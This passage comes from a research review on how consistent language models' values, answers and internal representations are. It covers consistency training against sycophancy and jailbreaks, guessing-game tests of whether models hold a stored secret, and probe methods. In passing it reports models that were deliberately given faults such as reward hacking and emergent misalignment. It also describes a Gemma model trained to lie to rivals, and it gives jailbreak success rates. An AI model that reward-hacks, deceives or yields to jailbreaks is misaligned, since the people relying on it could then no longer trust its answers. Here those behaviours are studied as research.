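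Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that one can fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices without learning how the model will choose next. They took statements from the same collection and varied one property of each in seven steps, such as the severity of a recession, from very deep to mild. If a model prefers a medium recession to some unrelated outcome, it should also prefer a milder one to that outcome. A second language model checked the steps, and 100 of the 146 seven-step "ladders" passed. The researchers then paired each version with each of 30 fixed statements and ran 20 trials per pair, reversing the order of the options in half of them.

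This gives 3,000 curves for each model, one for each combination of a ladder and a fixed statement. A curve passes if the model always chooses a better version at least as often as a worse one. The table shows the share of curves that passed, with and without written reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5, base model | 10.1% | – |
| GLM-4.5, fine-tuned | 79.5% | 70.7% |
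| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

When the models directly compared two versions from the same ladder, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. But their answers were often inconsistent with that ordering when they compared the versions with something else.

Model size did not predict the scores. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights reached 60.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Reasoning helped every GPT-5.4 model but lowered the score of the fine-tuned GLM-4.5. Ajayi and colleagues add that developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. Their test differs from those of Mazeika and colleagues, who asked whether choices within a fixed set were consistent with one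 another, so a model could pass the earlier tests and fail this one.

The jump from 10.1% to 79.5% in GLM-4.5, which runs against Moore and colleagues' finding, may overstate the effect of fine-tuning on coherence. A single tiny dip makes a curve fail, and Ajayi and colleagues scored the base model by its log-probabilities, which presumably vary a little from step to step. On the measures that tolerate small dips, the base model responded to the differences between versions at least as reliably as the fine-tuned model. For example, a statistical test found a rising trend in 87.4% of the base model's curves and 79.1% of the fine-tuned model's.

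A flat curve also passes the strict test, because it never falls. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, but only 58.0% of its curves showed a rising trend, the lowest share in the study, and its average choices hardly changed from the worst version of the statement to the best. Some of that score may come from firm preferences that no version of the statement could change. Such preferences could be sensible when the fixed statement describes something far better or far worse, but a strong prior for one option would produce the same flat curve.

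### What models report and what they do

The last measure compares a model's self-descriptions with its decisions. Du, Sun and colleagues used portraits to elicit the self-descriptions and scenarios to elicit the decisions. Stability in one did not imply stability in the other, as GLM4-9B's results showed. The models also rated their confidence from 0 to 1, but these ratings did not always track how stable the answers were, so a model can report that it is certain and give a different answer on the next attempt.

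Du, Sun and colleagues conclude that current models lack a reliable internal mechanism for stable reasoning about values. But their evidence is entirely behavioural and fits other explanations. A model might hold some stable information about values that the six-point scale doesn't reveal, much as Llama 3 in the counting experiment had an ability that it showed only after an extra instruction.

Pres and colleagues describe two ways of training such agreement. Developers can change the model's self-descriptions to fit its behaviour, which makes its reports more accurate but leaves its decisions as they were. They can also change its behaviour, and so its decisions, to fit the descriptions. Both methods raise the same score, so a higher score alone would not show whether the descriptions or the decisions had changed.

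### The stage of training that moves expressed values

Most of these experiments test finished models. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) instead followed four base models through training, all from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and with 3 to 8 billion weights. They collected 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and had every saved version of each model answer each question five times. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic.

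Supervised fine-tuning changed these stances quickly, and the direction depended on the data. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak within the first 9% of training steps. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, did not make it more neutral but raised its probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Both datasets were built to teach models to follow instructions, and the change in values was a side effect.

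Preference training after supervised fine-tuning did little to change the stances. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to standard datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers tend to express nearly the same values. This makes sense for DPO, whose loss depends only on the difference between the two answers. If both express the same stance on immigration, training on the pair does little to change the model's stance. When Bhatia and colleagues built synthetic pairs whose answers did differ in values, preference training could change the stances, by an amount that depended on the algorithm. The lack of change after ordinary preference training therefore doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning has fixed a model's values firmly in place.

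The measure is an average stance, so it doesn't show how consistent a model's answers are. A model could score 50% support on a topic by wavering on every question or by firmly supporting half of the proposals and opposing the rest. The results do show that ordinary fine-tuning can change a model's prior on a subject early and unintentionally.

### Training for the same answer, or for the same activations

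Developers can also train models directly for consistency. Most of this work concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Here it counts as a failure of consistency across wordings, because the model answers correctly when asked only the question but incorrectly when the user first suggests a wrong answer.

Chua and colleagues introduced bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which works on the answers. It starts with a clean prompt, for example a multiple-choice question about 2 + 2. The model answers it before any training, and the developers save that answer. They then make a wrapped prompt by adding a cue, such as "I like answer A", where A is wrong. Finally they fine-tune the model to give the saved answer to the wrapped prompt:

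$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{clean}}\mid p_{\text{wrapped}}), \qquad y_{\text{clean}}\sim\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid p_{\text{clean}})$$

Here θ₀ is the weights before this training, and y_clean is the saved answer. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the model itself generates the example answers. Nobody has to supply the correct solution, but if the model gets the clean question wrong, it will learn to repeat that mistake when the cue is present.

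Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the activations instead. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, after a preliminary patching experiment. In Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion weights, they replaced the activations on the wrapped prompt with those from the clean prompt, at every layer and prompt token. The model avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without patching. Patching a single layer raised the figure only to 65%, so the cue's influence must travel through several layers.

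ACT trains the network to produce such activations by itself. The clean and wrapped prompts end in the same tokens, usually the question. For these shared tokens, the loss measures how far the activations on the wrapped prompt are from those of the original model on the clean prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}})-h_{\theta_0,t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\big\|^2\Big]$$

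The vector h is the activation of token t at layer l, and the average is over all layers and all shared tokens. The activations on the clean prompt are a fixed target. The loss includes no answers, and the model learns only to process the question as if the cue were absent. Irpan and colleagues first tried to match every token of the prompt, but the model then behaved in unintended ways.

The comparison of the two methods covered four Gemma models, with 2 to 27 billion weights, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using a broad set of multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy about equally, though ACT tended to reduce it slightly more. BCT was better for accuracy on the unaltered questions. On the small Gemma 2, ACT raised the rate of avoiding the user's wrong answer to 64%, compared with 86% for patching, so training had removed only part of the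 cue's influence.

The methods differed far more on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer harmful requests. Jailbreaks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash 5.7% of the time on average after BCT and 38.1% after ACT. However, BCT also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful.

Since BCT and ACT had similar effects on sycophancy, Irpan and colleagues asked whether they were the same method. If they were, training with one should also lower the other's loss. But in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, ACT hardly reduced the BCT loss, and BCT moved the activations on clean and wrapped prompts further apart.

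The model trained with BCT gave more similar answers to the two prompts although its activations had become less similar. This is the most direct evidence so far that answers can become more consistent without activations becoming more uniform. The model might still have kept a stable representation of the correct answer, because the distance between activations includes differences unrelated to the answer. To find out, researchers would have to locate the information about the answer and intervene on it. Similarly, ACT's loss can make a pattern of activations more stable when a cue is added, but this does not show what the pattern represents.

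### Later variants and their transfer

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adds two methods to the comparison. Attention consistency training (AttCT) matches how strongly each token attends to the others between the clean and wrapped prompts. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) instead matches values inside the MLP, the part of each layer that processes tokens separately. Both performed comparably to the earlier methods on sycophancy.

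Training a model with ACT, AttCT or MLPCT also lowered the losses of the other two, while training with BCT lowered mainly BCT's own loss. The first three methods, which work on the model's internals, also shifted the activations in similar directions, and adding the shift from one of them to the original model reproduced the later effects of the others. BCT's shift had no correlation with theirs in the middle layers and pointed partly in the opposite direction in deeper ones. So at least two distinct internal changes seem to make a model less sycophantic.

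Gautam and colleagues then tested whether training against one fault helped with others, using Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights. BCT on jailbreak data alone also reduced sycophancy. After repeated rejections, the model's replies can start to resemble frustration. But BCT that taught it to stay calm and keep engaging made it worse at refusing jailbreaks. The correction it learned apparently extended beyond the fault the training was meant to fix.

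Too much invariance can make a model ignore useful information. A model that reads many biographical facts about a person may start to answer as that person. BCT and MLPCT both reduced this behaviour to about zero, but after MLPCT the model could no longer make constructive use of even harmless biographical information. A stable representation has to ignore information irrelevant to its content while still responding to relevant information, and matching activations across prompts does not by itself separate the two.

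### When training makes a fault more consistent

Consistency training uses the model's own behaviour as its standard, so it might entrench bad behaviour as easily as good. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this on 108 models that they had deliberately given a fault. They started from seven open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion weights and fine-tuned copies to show one of four faults:

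- sycophancy;
- reward hacking, in which the model exploits loopholes in how a task is scored;
- emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad answer leads to bad answers on other subjects;
- reliance on a spurious correlation, such as a link between the word "ambiance" and the rating in a restaurant review.

Africa and Mani then applied seven consistency methods to the faulty models and compared how often the fault appeared before and after. Two of the methods were BCT and ACT. In the other five, the model generated its own training answers. For example, one method picked the most probable of three samples, another kept an answer only if it agreed across formats, and a third had the model revise a draft.

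The outcome depended on the fault. The methods generally reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment. The most effective ones reduced reward hacking in 80% of training runs and emergent misalignment in about three quarters. Spurious correlations hardly changed. Sycophancy mostly grew, falling in only 12% to 42% of runs depending on the method. These percentages show how often a fault decreased, not by how much.

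Some methods generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose a model gives a sycophantic answer 60% of the time, and such a method chooses among three answers. If the score is unrelated to sycophancy, the chosen answers will still be sycophantic 60% of the time. If sycophantic answers always score higher, the share rises to 94%, because only one of the three needs to be sycophantic. If they always score lower, it drops to 22%. Africa and Mani prove more generally that such a method amplifies a fault if higher-scoring answers are more likely to show it, and suppresses it if they are less likely to.

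In most of Africa and Mani's experiments, however, the scores had little connection with the fault, so selection could not explain the changes. Fine-tuning the models on their own unselected answers also produced much of the reduction in reward hacking and emergent misalignment. Choosing and revising answers did contribute to the increase in sycophancy. Africa and Mani propose that training for consistency weakens brittle faults, which come and go with the sample or the wording, and reinforces faults that are already stable.

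The training examples that produced sycophancy showed users proposing correct answers to greatest common divisor problems and a model confirming them. A model could learn from these examples either to check the arithmetic or simply to agree. The sycophantic models also confirmed wrong answers, for instance that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8. A strong prior for agreeing would make such a model very consistent across samples and wordings, and further training on its own answers would give it more examples of agreement.

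Sycophancy also tended to grow under BCT and ACT, which is more surprising because both methods had reduced it in Irpan and colleagues' experiments. Irpan and colleagues started from ordinary assistants, whereas Africa and Mani started from models that had just learned to confirm whatever the user proposed. Irpan and colleagues warn that their methods depend on good behaviour on the clean prompt and could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe. The studies also used different models and questions, and neither shows which difference reversed the result.

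## Can a model answer consistently with no stored choice behind the answers?

A model can answer many questions about a secret without contradicting itself, even if it has never chosen one. Suppose a user asks a model to think of a number from one to ten. The model answers no to "Is it greater than five?" and yes to "Is it even?", which leaves two and four. To stay consistent, each answer only has to leave at least one number possible, and the conversation so far contains all the information needed to do that. Researchers have therefore designed tests that a model without a stored secret should fail.

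### Adding up the yes answers

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, gave 17 models from 2024 and 2025 the same opening. A user asks for an integer between 1 and 10, and a scripted reply confirms that the model has thought of one. The next message asks about a single number, for example "Is the number you're thinking of 7?" The researchers put each of the ten questions to each model 200 times and recorded how often it said yes. A player who picks one number per game and answers honestly would say yes to only one of the ten questions in any game. Over many games, the ten frequencies should therefore add up to one:

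$$\sum_{k=1}^{10} P(\text{yes}\mid \text{"Is it } k\text{?"}) = 1$$

Seven models never said yes to any number, so their sums were zero. They included two versions of GPT-4o. Four more stayed below 0.05, one of them at −0.005, which must be an error because probabilities cannot add up to a negative number. The other six had these sums:

| Model | Sum |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights | 1.195 |
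| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1.085 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 0.980 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.640 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 0.465 |
| o3-mini | 0.205 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the models with sums far from one had not stored a number. That is plausible, but "no" is the right answer to nine of the ten questions. A strong prior for "no" could hide a stored number, just as a preference for common words led Llama 3 to answer "infield" after correctly decoding the letters of "infidel".

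A sum close to one doesn't prove that the model stored a number either. The August version of GPT-4o came close to one with ten numbers to choose from, but its sum was 2.180 with three and 0.080 with twenty, so the result for ten may have been a coincidence. When models said yes, it was often to seven, and with larger ranges GPT-4o favoured numbers ending in seven, such as 17 and 37.

A prior like this can pass the test by itself. A model could say yes to seven with probability 0.91 and to each of the other nine numbers with probability 0.01. These probabilities sum to exactly one, even though the model has stored nothing during the conversation. The sum is also one for a model that says yes to each number with probability 0.1.

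A stricter test would ask each of the ten questions in a separate copy of the same conversation and require exactly one yes. A model that had stored a number would pass every time. The model that says yes 10% of the time would pass in about 39% of attempts, but the model with the strong prior for seven would pass in about 84%. Fine-tuning that strengthened this prior would raise the pass rate further, without giving the model any way to store a number that changes from game to game.

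Huang and colleagues also had models imagine an object and compare it with others, in up to 250 questions such as "Is the object heavier than an elephant?" GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, most often after 20 to 30 questions. GPT-4o answered all 250 questions without contradicting itself in 27 of its 200 games; in the others, it most often failed after 30 to 40 questions. If the models remembered an object, the last question should be no harder than the first. The results fit better with models having to reconcile each answer with all the earlier ones, which gets harder as the game goes on.

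In a third game, the model picks four numbers, then shuffles and discards them according to instructions. If it follows them correctly, the last number left always equals one it set aside earlier. In a revised version of the experiment, no model scored above 26% when it had to answer immediately, while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, was right in all 150 attempts. But because the replies before the final question followed a script, DeepSeek-R1 could pick its four numbers at the end, work through the steps in its reasoning and give a consistent answer without having stored a choice at the start of the game.

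### Forking a game of Hangman

In Hangman, one player picks a secret word and the other guesses letters. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues argue in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) that a model which sees only the public conversation cannot host this game properly. Suppose the board shows "_ a _ e", which fits both "game" and "cave", and the user guesses the letter m. If the secret is "game", the model has to fill in the m, and if it is "cave", the model has to say there is none. But the probabilities of its replies depend only on the conversation, which is the same in both cases, so it cannot give the right reply in both.

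Baldelli and colleagues call this an impossibility theorem. It covers secrets that can differ between games with the same transcript, but it does not rule out a secret that the model's weights fix in advance. A model whose secret word was always "jazz" could answer every guess correctly, and many other words would still seem possible to the user for most of the game.

The researchers tested four open-weight models: the 20- and 120-billion-parameter versions of GPT-OSS and the 32- and 235-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. After four turns, they copied the conversation several times. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its secret word. In each of five others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word, using a different word each time. All five words fitted the board, and one was the word the model had revealed. A model passed if it said yes to that word and no to the other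 four. Random yes-or-no answers would pass about 3% of the time.

In a second game, which used the same procedure, the model played a patient with a hidden illness, as practice for medical students. Each figure in the table is the range across the four models, with 50 games per model.

| What the model could keep between turns | Hangman | Hidden illness |
|---|---|---|
| Only the public conversation | 2–12% | 2–26% |
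| All of its private reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Short private notes, rewritten each turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

In the first condition, Baldelli and colleagues deleted the model's reasoning after each turn, as standard chat interfaces do, so a model may have written down a word on the first turn and lost it before the second. Four existing memory systems did no better in Hangman, scoring 0% to 14%. These systems save and retrieve parts of the conversation, so they had no record of a word that had never appeared in it.

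Models without a saved secret failed in different ways. The smaller GPT-OSS usually said no to every candidate, including the word it had just revealed in another copy of the conversation. The larger GPT-OSS often said yes to several words in Hangman but no to every illness in the medical game. Qwen3 with 32 billion weights often gave away the illness during the conversation, which explains some of the low scores in the second column. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that training for helpfulness and transparency encourages this, but they did not compare the models with their base versions.

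### Training a model to stick to its target

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to track a model's secret choice through a guessing game, then used fine-tuning to make that choice more stable. The model gets ten random numbers between 0 and 99, each labelled with an index from 0 to 9, and must secretly choose one. A second model tries to find it with yes/no questions. After each answer, the researchers copy the conversation and ask in the copy, "What is the specific target's index you selected?" The main game continues without this question.

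The drift rate is the number of index changes divided by the number of turns. GPT-4o's drift rate was 43.36%, and it changed its index at least once in every dialogue. Another language model checked the yes/no answers for contradictions and apparently found none in GPT-4o's games. If so, GPT-4o's yes/no answers were consistent even though the target it named kept changing.

"Apparently" is necessary because the paper contradicts itself about this measure. It defines the score as the share of dialogues without a violation, but marks lower scores as better and describes a drop as a reduction in violations. It is more likely that lower scores mean fewer violations. Under the formal definition, one kind of fine-tuning would have made contradictions far more common, even though the training dialogues contained none.

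For the fine-tuning experiment, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, an already fine-tuned model with 14 billion weights, on 1,009 dialogues, using this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P^{\,t}_{\text{probe}}\,\|\,P_{\text{initial}}\big)+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\Big]$$

P_initial is the model's probability distribution over the ten indices when the researchers first ask for its target, and P_probe^t is the distribution at turn t. The first term is a KL penalty like the one in RLHF, except that the reference is the model's own first answer. The cross-entropy term, 𝓛_CE, is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on answers to the side question. α and β weight the two terms, and setting either to zero leaves only the other term.

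| Training | Drift rate | Dialogues with any drift | Turn-to-turn KL | Dialogues with contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.83% | 100% | 3.30 | 100% |
| Cross-entropy only | 31.63% | 76.19% | 0.47 | 14.29% |
| KL only | 13.99% | 95.24% | 1.41 | 100% |
| Both | 14.48% | 95.24% | 1.46 | 95.24% |

Cross-entropy training removed most of the contradictions among the yes/no answers but hardly changed the drift rate, which measures how often the model changed the target it stated in answer to the side question. KL training cut the drift rate by more than half, yet every dialogue still contained a contradiction. If the stated target reflected a stored number that also controlled the yes/no answers, the two measures should have improved together.

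The sample is small, apparently 21 dialogues. The table's percentages of dialogues match 16, 3 and 20 out of 21, and the reported standard deviations fit that sample size. Luo and colleagues generated their dialogues as a tree in which one conversation at each level splits into three, so ten levels would produce exactly 21 complete dialogues. These would share some opening turns and probably the same ten numbers, so they would provide less evidence than 21 separate games. The drop in contradictions from 21 dialogues to 3 is still large, but the small change in drift after cross-entropy training could easily be chance.

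The turn-to-turn KL column shows how much the probabilities for the ten indices changed between consecutive turns. Luo and colleagues conclude that KL training stabilises the model's beliefs, but by this measure cross-entropy training was the most stabilising. The measures may give different results because the KL loss compares each turn with the first one, not with the one before. Drift also counts only changes in which index is most probable, so a tiny shift between two almost equally probable indices can count, while a large shift that leaves the same index on top doesn't.

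A more basic problem with calling these probabilities a belief is that Luo and colleagues read them from the model's answer to a question, not from its activations during the game. The KL loss also applies only to output probabilities, whereas activation consistency training compares activations directly. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, points out that the side question adds tokens to the conversation, so the answer shows what the model favours after reading the question. The model may have had no target before reading it.

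To test this, Shkolnikov asked two open-weight models, Gemma 4 (26 billion weights) and Qwen 3.6 (27 billion), to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". When he later asked for the choice, the answers were spread across the ten options, and repeated questions produced drift similar to that in the earlier study. He then added the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8." to the conversation. The models gave this option about 99.9% of the probability, and the drift almost disappeared. When the text included a choice the models had sampled themselves, they kept to it in about 99% of cases. Drift like that measured by Luo and colleagues is therefore what one would expect if the model had never chosen a target.

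### Does a transformer have anywhere to keep a secret?

A common explanation for these failures is that a language model has no memory between turns apart from the text of the conversation. Jahrens and Martinetz (2025), in *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It*, turn this into a formal argument. A user asks a model to choose rock, paper or scissors without naming its choice, and the model replies that it has chosen. Its internal state at that point is a fixed function of the tokens so far, so someone who knows the tokens learns nothing more about the next output by also knowing the state:

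$$\text{State}_t=f(X_1,\dots,X_t)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad I(\text{State}_t;\,Y_t\mid X_1,\dots,X_t)=0$$

X_1 to X_t are the tokens, Y_t is the output, and I is the information the state provides about the output beyond what the tokens provide. The only randomness is in sampling the next token. If the model assigns a probability of one third to each of three options when the user asks for the choice, sampling determines the choice at that moment.

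Jahrens and Martinetz add that pretraining discourages a model from making a definite choice. Different people who write the same opening will have chosen different things, so a model gets the lowest loss by spreading its probability over all of them. They propose giving the model a random vector at the start of each conversation and fine-tuning it to make the same choices each time it receives the same vector. Fine-tuning could then create a secret that varies between conversations but stays fixed within each one. They argue for this method in theory and do not report a test of it.

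The formal argument does not rule out a network that picks a single number as a fixed function of the text. The network could compute a seven from one wording of the request and a three from another, and recompute the same number on every later turn. Jahrens and Martinetz would not count this as a thought, because their definition excludes anything that the visible text determines, but it could still be a stable internal representation, since such a representation doesn't have to be random.

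The model doesn't have to recompute the number, because the key–value cache could hold it. *Beyond Speedup* (2026), which is about using this cache for other tasks, describes how transformers use it to save work. At each layer, the program stores two vectors for every past token, and attention reads them when the model processes new ones. In the usual kind of language model, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if the activations of the reply "I've thought of a number" contained a seven, later questions could not change it. Clearing the cache would not erase the seven either, since processing the same text again would produce the same activations, apart from rounding.

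As Jahrens and Martinetz also describe, a number that the network works out in a deep layer is available only to the layers after it, even when the model processes later tokens. The model might therefore be able to name the number when asked but have too few layers left to compare it with fifty or check whether it is prime. But the spread of answers in Shkolnikov's experiment suggests that the models had not settled on an option before he asked, so architecture alone does not explain the failures in the games.

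### Evidence that models can use earlier activations

Anthropic's 2025 paper *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* provides evidence that models sometimes use earlier activations as well as the text. The researchers showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but replaced the answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When they asked on the next turn whether the word was intended, the model usually answered that it was an accident.

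The researchers then repeated the conversation, but added a vector for "bread" to the model's activations while it processed the text before that word. The vector came from the model's activations when asked about bread. Now the model more often said that it had meant to say the word, and sometimes invented a reason. Adding the vector only after the word had appeared had no similar effect. The text was the same with and without the vector, so the model's later answer must have depended on activations from earlier in the conversation.

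In another experiment, the researchers told a model to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". As the model wrote, its activations moved towards the vector for that word. In Claude Opus 4.1 the effect faded before the final layer, so it had practically no influence on what the model wrote. A model can therefore carry a word in its activations without putting it in its answer. But the instructions named the word, so the model did not have to choose it.

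*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tested whether models could notice and name a concept that researchers had added to their activations. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in only about 20% of attempts, even at the best layer and strength. Base models often claimed to notice a concept when none had been added, and none of them identified added concepts at a higher rate than they raised false alarms. Fine-tuning therefore seems to help bring out the ability, though the experiment does not show whether it creates a new mechanism or makes an existing one easier to use. The test is also artificial, since normal training does not involve adding vectors to a model's activations.

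*Hidden Commitment* (2026) examined when a choice becomes detectable in a model's activations. The models could answer from either of two documents that supported different answers, and the study used probes to predict which one they would use. In a Qwen model, a probe applied while the answer was forming predicted this almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.994 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation). Probes at the end of the prompt and at the first token of the response were much weaker. The main probe still worked when the order of the documents was swapped, so it was not just detecting their position. In this task, at least, the model seems to have committed to a document mainly while answering and not beforehand.

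A similar probe could be used to check whether the model's activations encode the secret number when it writes "I've thought of a number", before the user has asked anything about it. Patching in the pattern for a different number would then show whether the later yes/no answers depend on the stored number.

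## How are changes inside a model measured, and when do the measures mislead?

Researchers measure internal change by comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. Probes, similarity scores, feature dictionaries and causal interventions can all produce false positives and false negatives.

### Control tasks for probes

A probe is a trained model, so some of its accuracy may come from what it has memorised. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the usual check, called a control task. For a probe that reads parts of speech, the researcher gives every distinct word a random tag and trains a second probe of the same design on these tags. Grammar doesn't predict the tags, so the second probe should succeed only by memorising them. The first probe's accuracy minus the second's is called selectivity. A probe that scores 97% on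 real tags and 90% on random ones has a selectivity of only 7 points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about what the activations encode.

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks that predicted parts of speech with similar accuracy. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend simple probes unless there is a good reason to use a more complex one.

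Selectivity, the gap between a probe's scores on real and random tags, can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. Each word is assigned a random tag, and activations contain a lot of information about which word they came from, so a probe that learns the random tags may still be using information in the activations.

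A good control tests whether a probe relies on a likely shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would work when patched. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have done well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. The real probes still outperformed this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model.

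### Reusing a probe or fitting a new one

A researcher can apply a base model's probe unchanged to the fine-tuned version to test whether the information is still readable along the same direction. Fitting a new probe to the fine-tuned model instead tests whether the information is readable at all. If the old probe fails and the new one succeeds, fine-tuning may have moved the information to a different direction. But the two probes can also differ because several directions fit each probe's training examples equally well, and fitting selects only one.

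*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how large that second effect can be. In a simple game, the system prompt gave Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model was supposed to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Using 14 variants of the system prompt, Jayabahu fitted probes for the true bit on conversations with allies and tested them on conversations with rivals.

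With the model's weights unchanged, a single probe fitted on a reference prompt and then frozen had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14 prompt variants. Probes fitted separately to each variant ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which on its own would suggest that some prompts had inverted the model's representation of the truth. On one variant, the separately fitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same trials, although both had been perfect on held-out conversations with allies.

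With an ally, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe fitted on conversations with allies could be tracking either. With a rival they are opposites, so a probe that tracks the answer ranks the trials in the wrong order. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model that had learned through reinforcement learning to deceive rivals, a probe fitted on allies scored 0.006 at the final layer. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, though it also had about twice as many training examples. A score near zero therefore doesn't show that a model has lost the information. But the prompt in this game states the bit, so the successful probe may only have read a copy of it.

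A crossed design makes better use of the two probes by applying each of them to both models.

| | Base model's activations | Fine-tuned model's activations |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe fitted on the base model** | Was the information readable before training? | Does the old way of reading it still work? |
| **Probe fitted on the fine-tuned model** | Does the new way of reading it also work on the base model? | Is the information readable after training? |

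If both probes score high on both models, the models contain the information in much the same readable form. If each probe works only on its own model, the information has survived but its format seems to have changed. If the new probe works on the fine-tuned model and neither probe works on the base model, training has made something newly readable. The new probe's score on the base model (lower left) is needed because a direction found in the fine-tuned model may have existed before training. Both probes need the same labelled examples, and those examples must separate the property from anything that usually accompanies it. Otherwise, all four scores can reflect what accompanies the property instead of the property itself.

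In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) swapped probes between checkpoints of models that judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Laubrock concludes that post-training mainly changed how the models turned information about authorship into an answer, and in several cases also changed how they represented that information. The same design would suit other properties, such as a learned persona.

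*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applied probes for harmful prompts from four base models, unchanged, to an instruction-tuned and a reasoning successor of each. The probes transferred although the activations had rotated. But Barez and colleagues note that a probe trained at one checkpoint generally works less well at another, so researchers need to test transfer for each pair of models.

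### A nearly perfect probe that failed on paraphrases

A probe can pass several of these controls and still fail to find anything stable. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) used low-rank adapters to fine-tune two versions of each of five base models with 1.4 to 9 billion weights. The "honest" version was trained on correct answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the "dishonest" version on plausible wrong ones. Zolfaghari then tested whether a linear probe could distinguish the two versions by their activations.

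After fine-tuning, the probe's AUROC was at least 0.9997 at the best layer of each model. The same procedure gave 0.725 to 0.838 before fine-tuning. With shuffled labels, the probe performed at chance, and a probe given only the length of the answers did little better. The original probes also transferred to MMLU, a set of exam questions, scoring 0.9125 to 1.000.

Zolfaghari then reworded 106 held-out TruthfulQA questions in three ways: replacing words, changing the sentence structure, and translating into another language and back. The direction learned from the original questions scored only 0.52 to 0.59 on the reworded questions, across all models and all three kinds of rewording. It therefore fails the requirement that a stable representation not depend on wording.

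Zolfaghari concludes that the direction is tied to the questions' surface phrasing. This is hard to reconcile with the MMLU result, because the exam questions share even less wording with TruthfulQA than the paraphrases do. Differences in how the inputs were prepared may have contributed, but we can't tell from this experiment.

As another control, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two further copies of each model on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty. A probe could tell these copies apart with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer on. Fine-tuning therefore seems to leave a detectable trace in the activations whatever the data contain. The direction of this trace hardly overlapped with the honesty direction (average cosine similarities were below 0.05), but removing it still made the honesty probe's probabilities less accurate.

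Near-perfect separation of two fine-tuned models is therefore weak evidence that they represent honesty differently. A more informative test is whether a probe can separate a single fixed network's correct answers from its wrong ones.

### Similar activations, different features

Similarity scores don't require choosing a property to probe. The most common one, cosine similarity, compares the directions of two vectors. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, applied it to the version of Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights. The experiment started from Google's instruction-tuned model, so it measured the effect of further fine-tuning, not the effect of turning a base model into an assistant.

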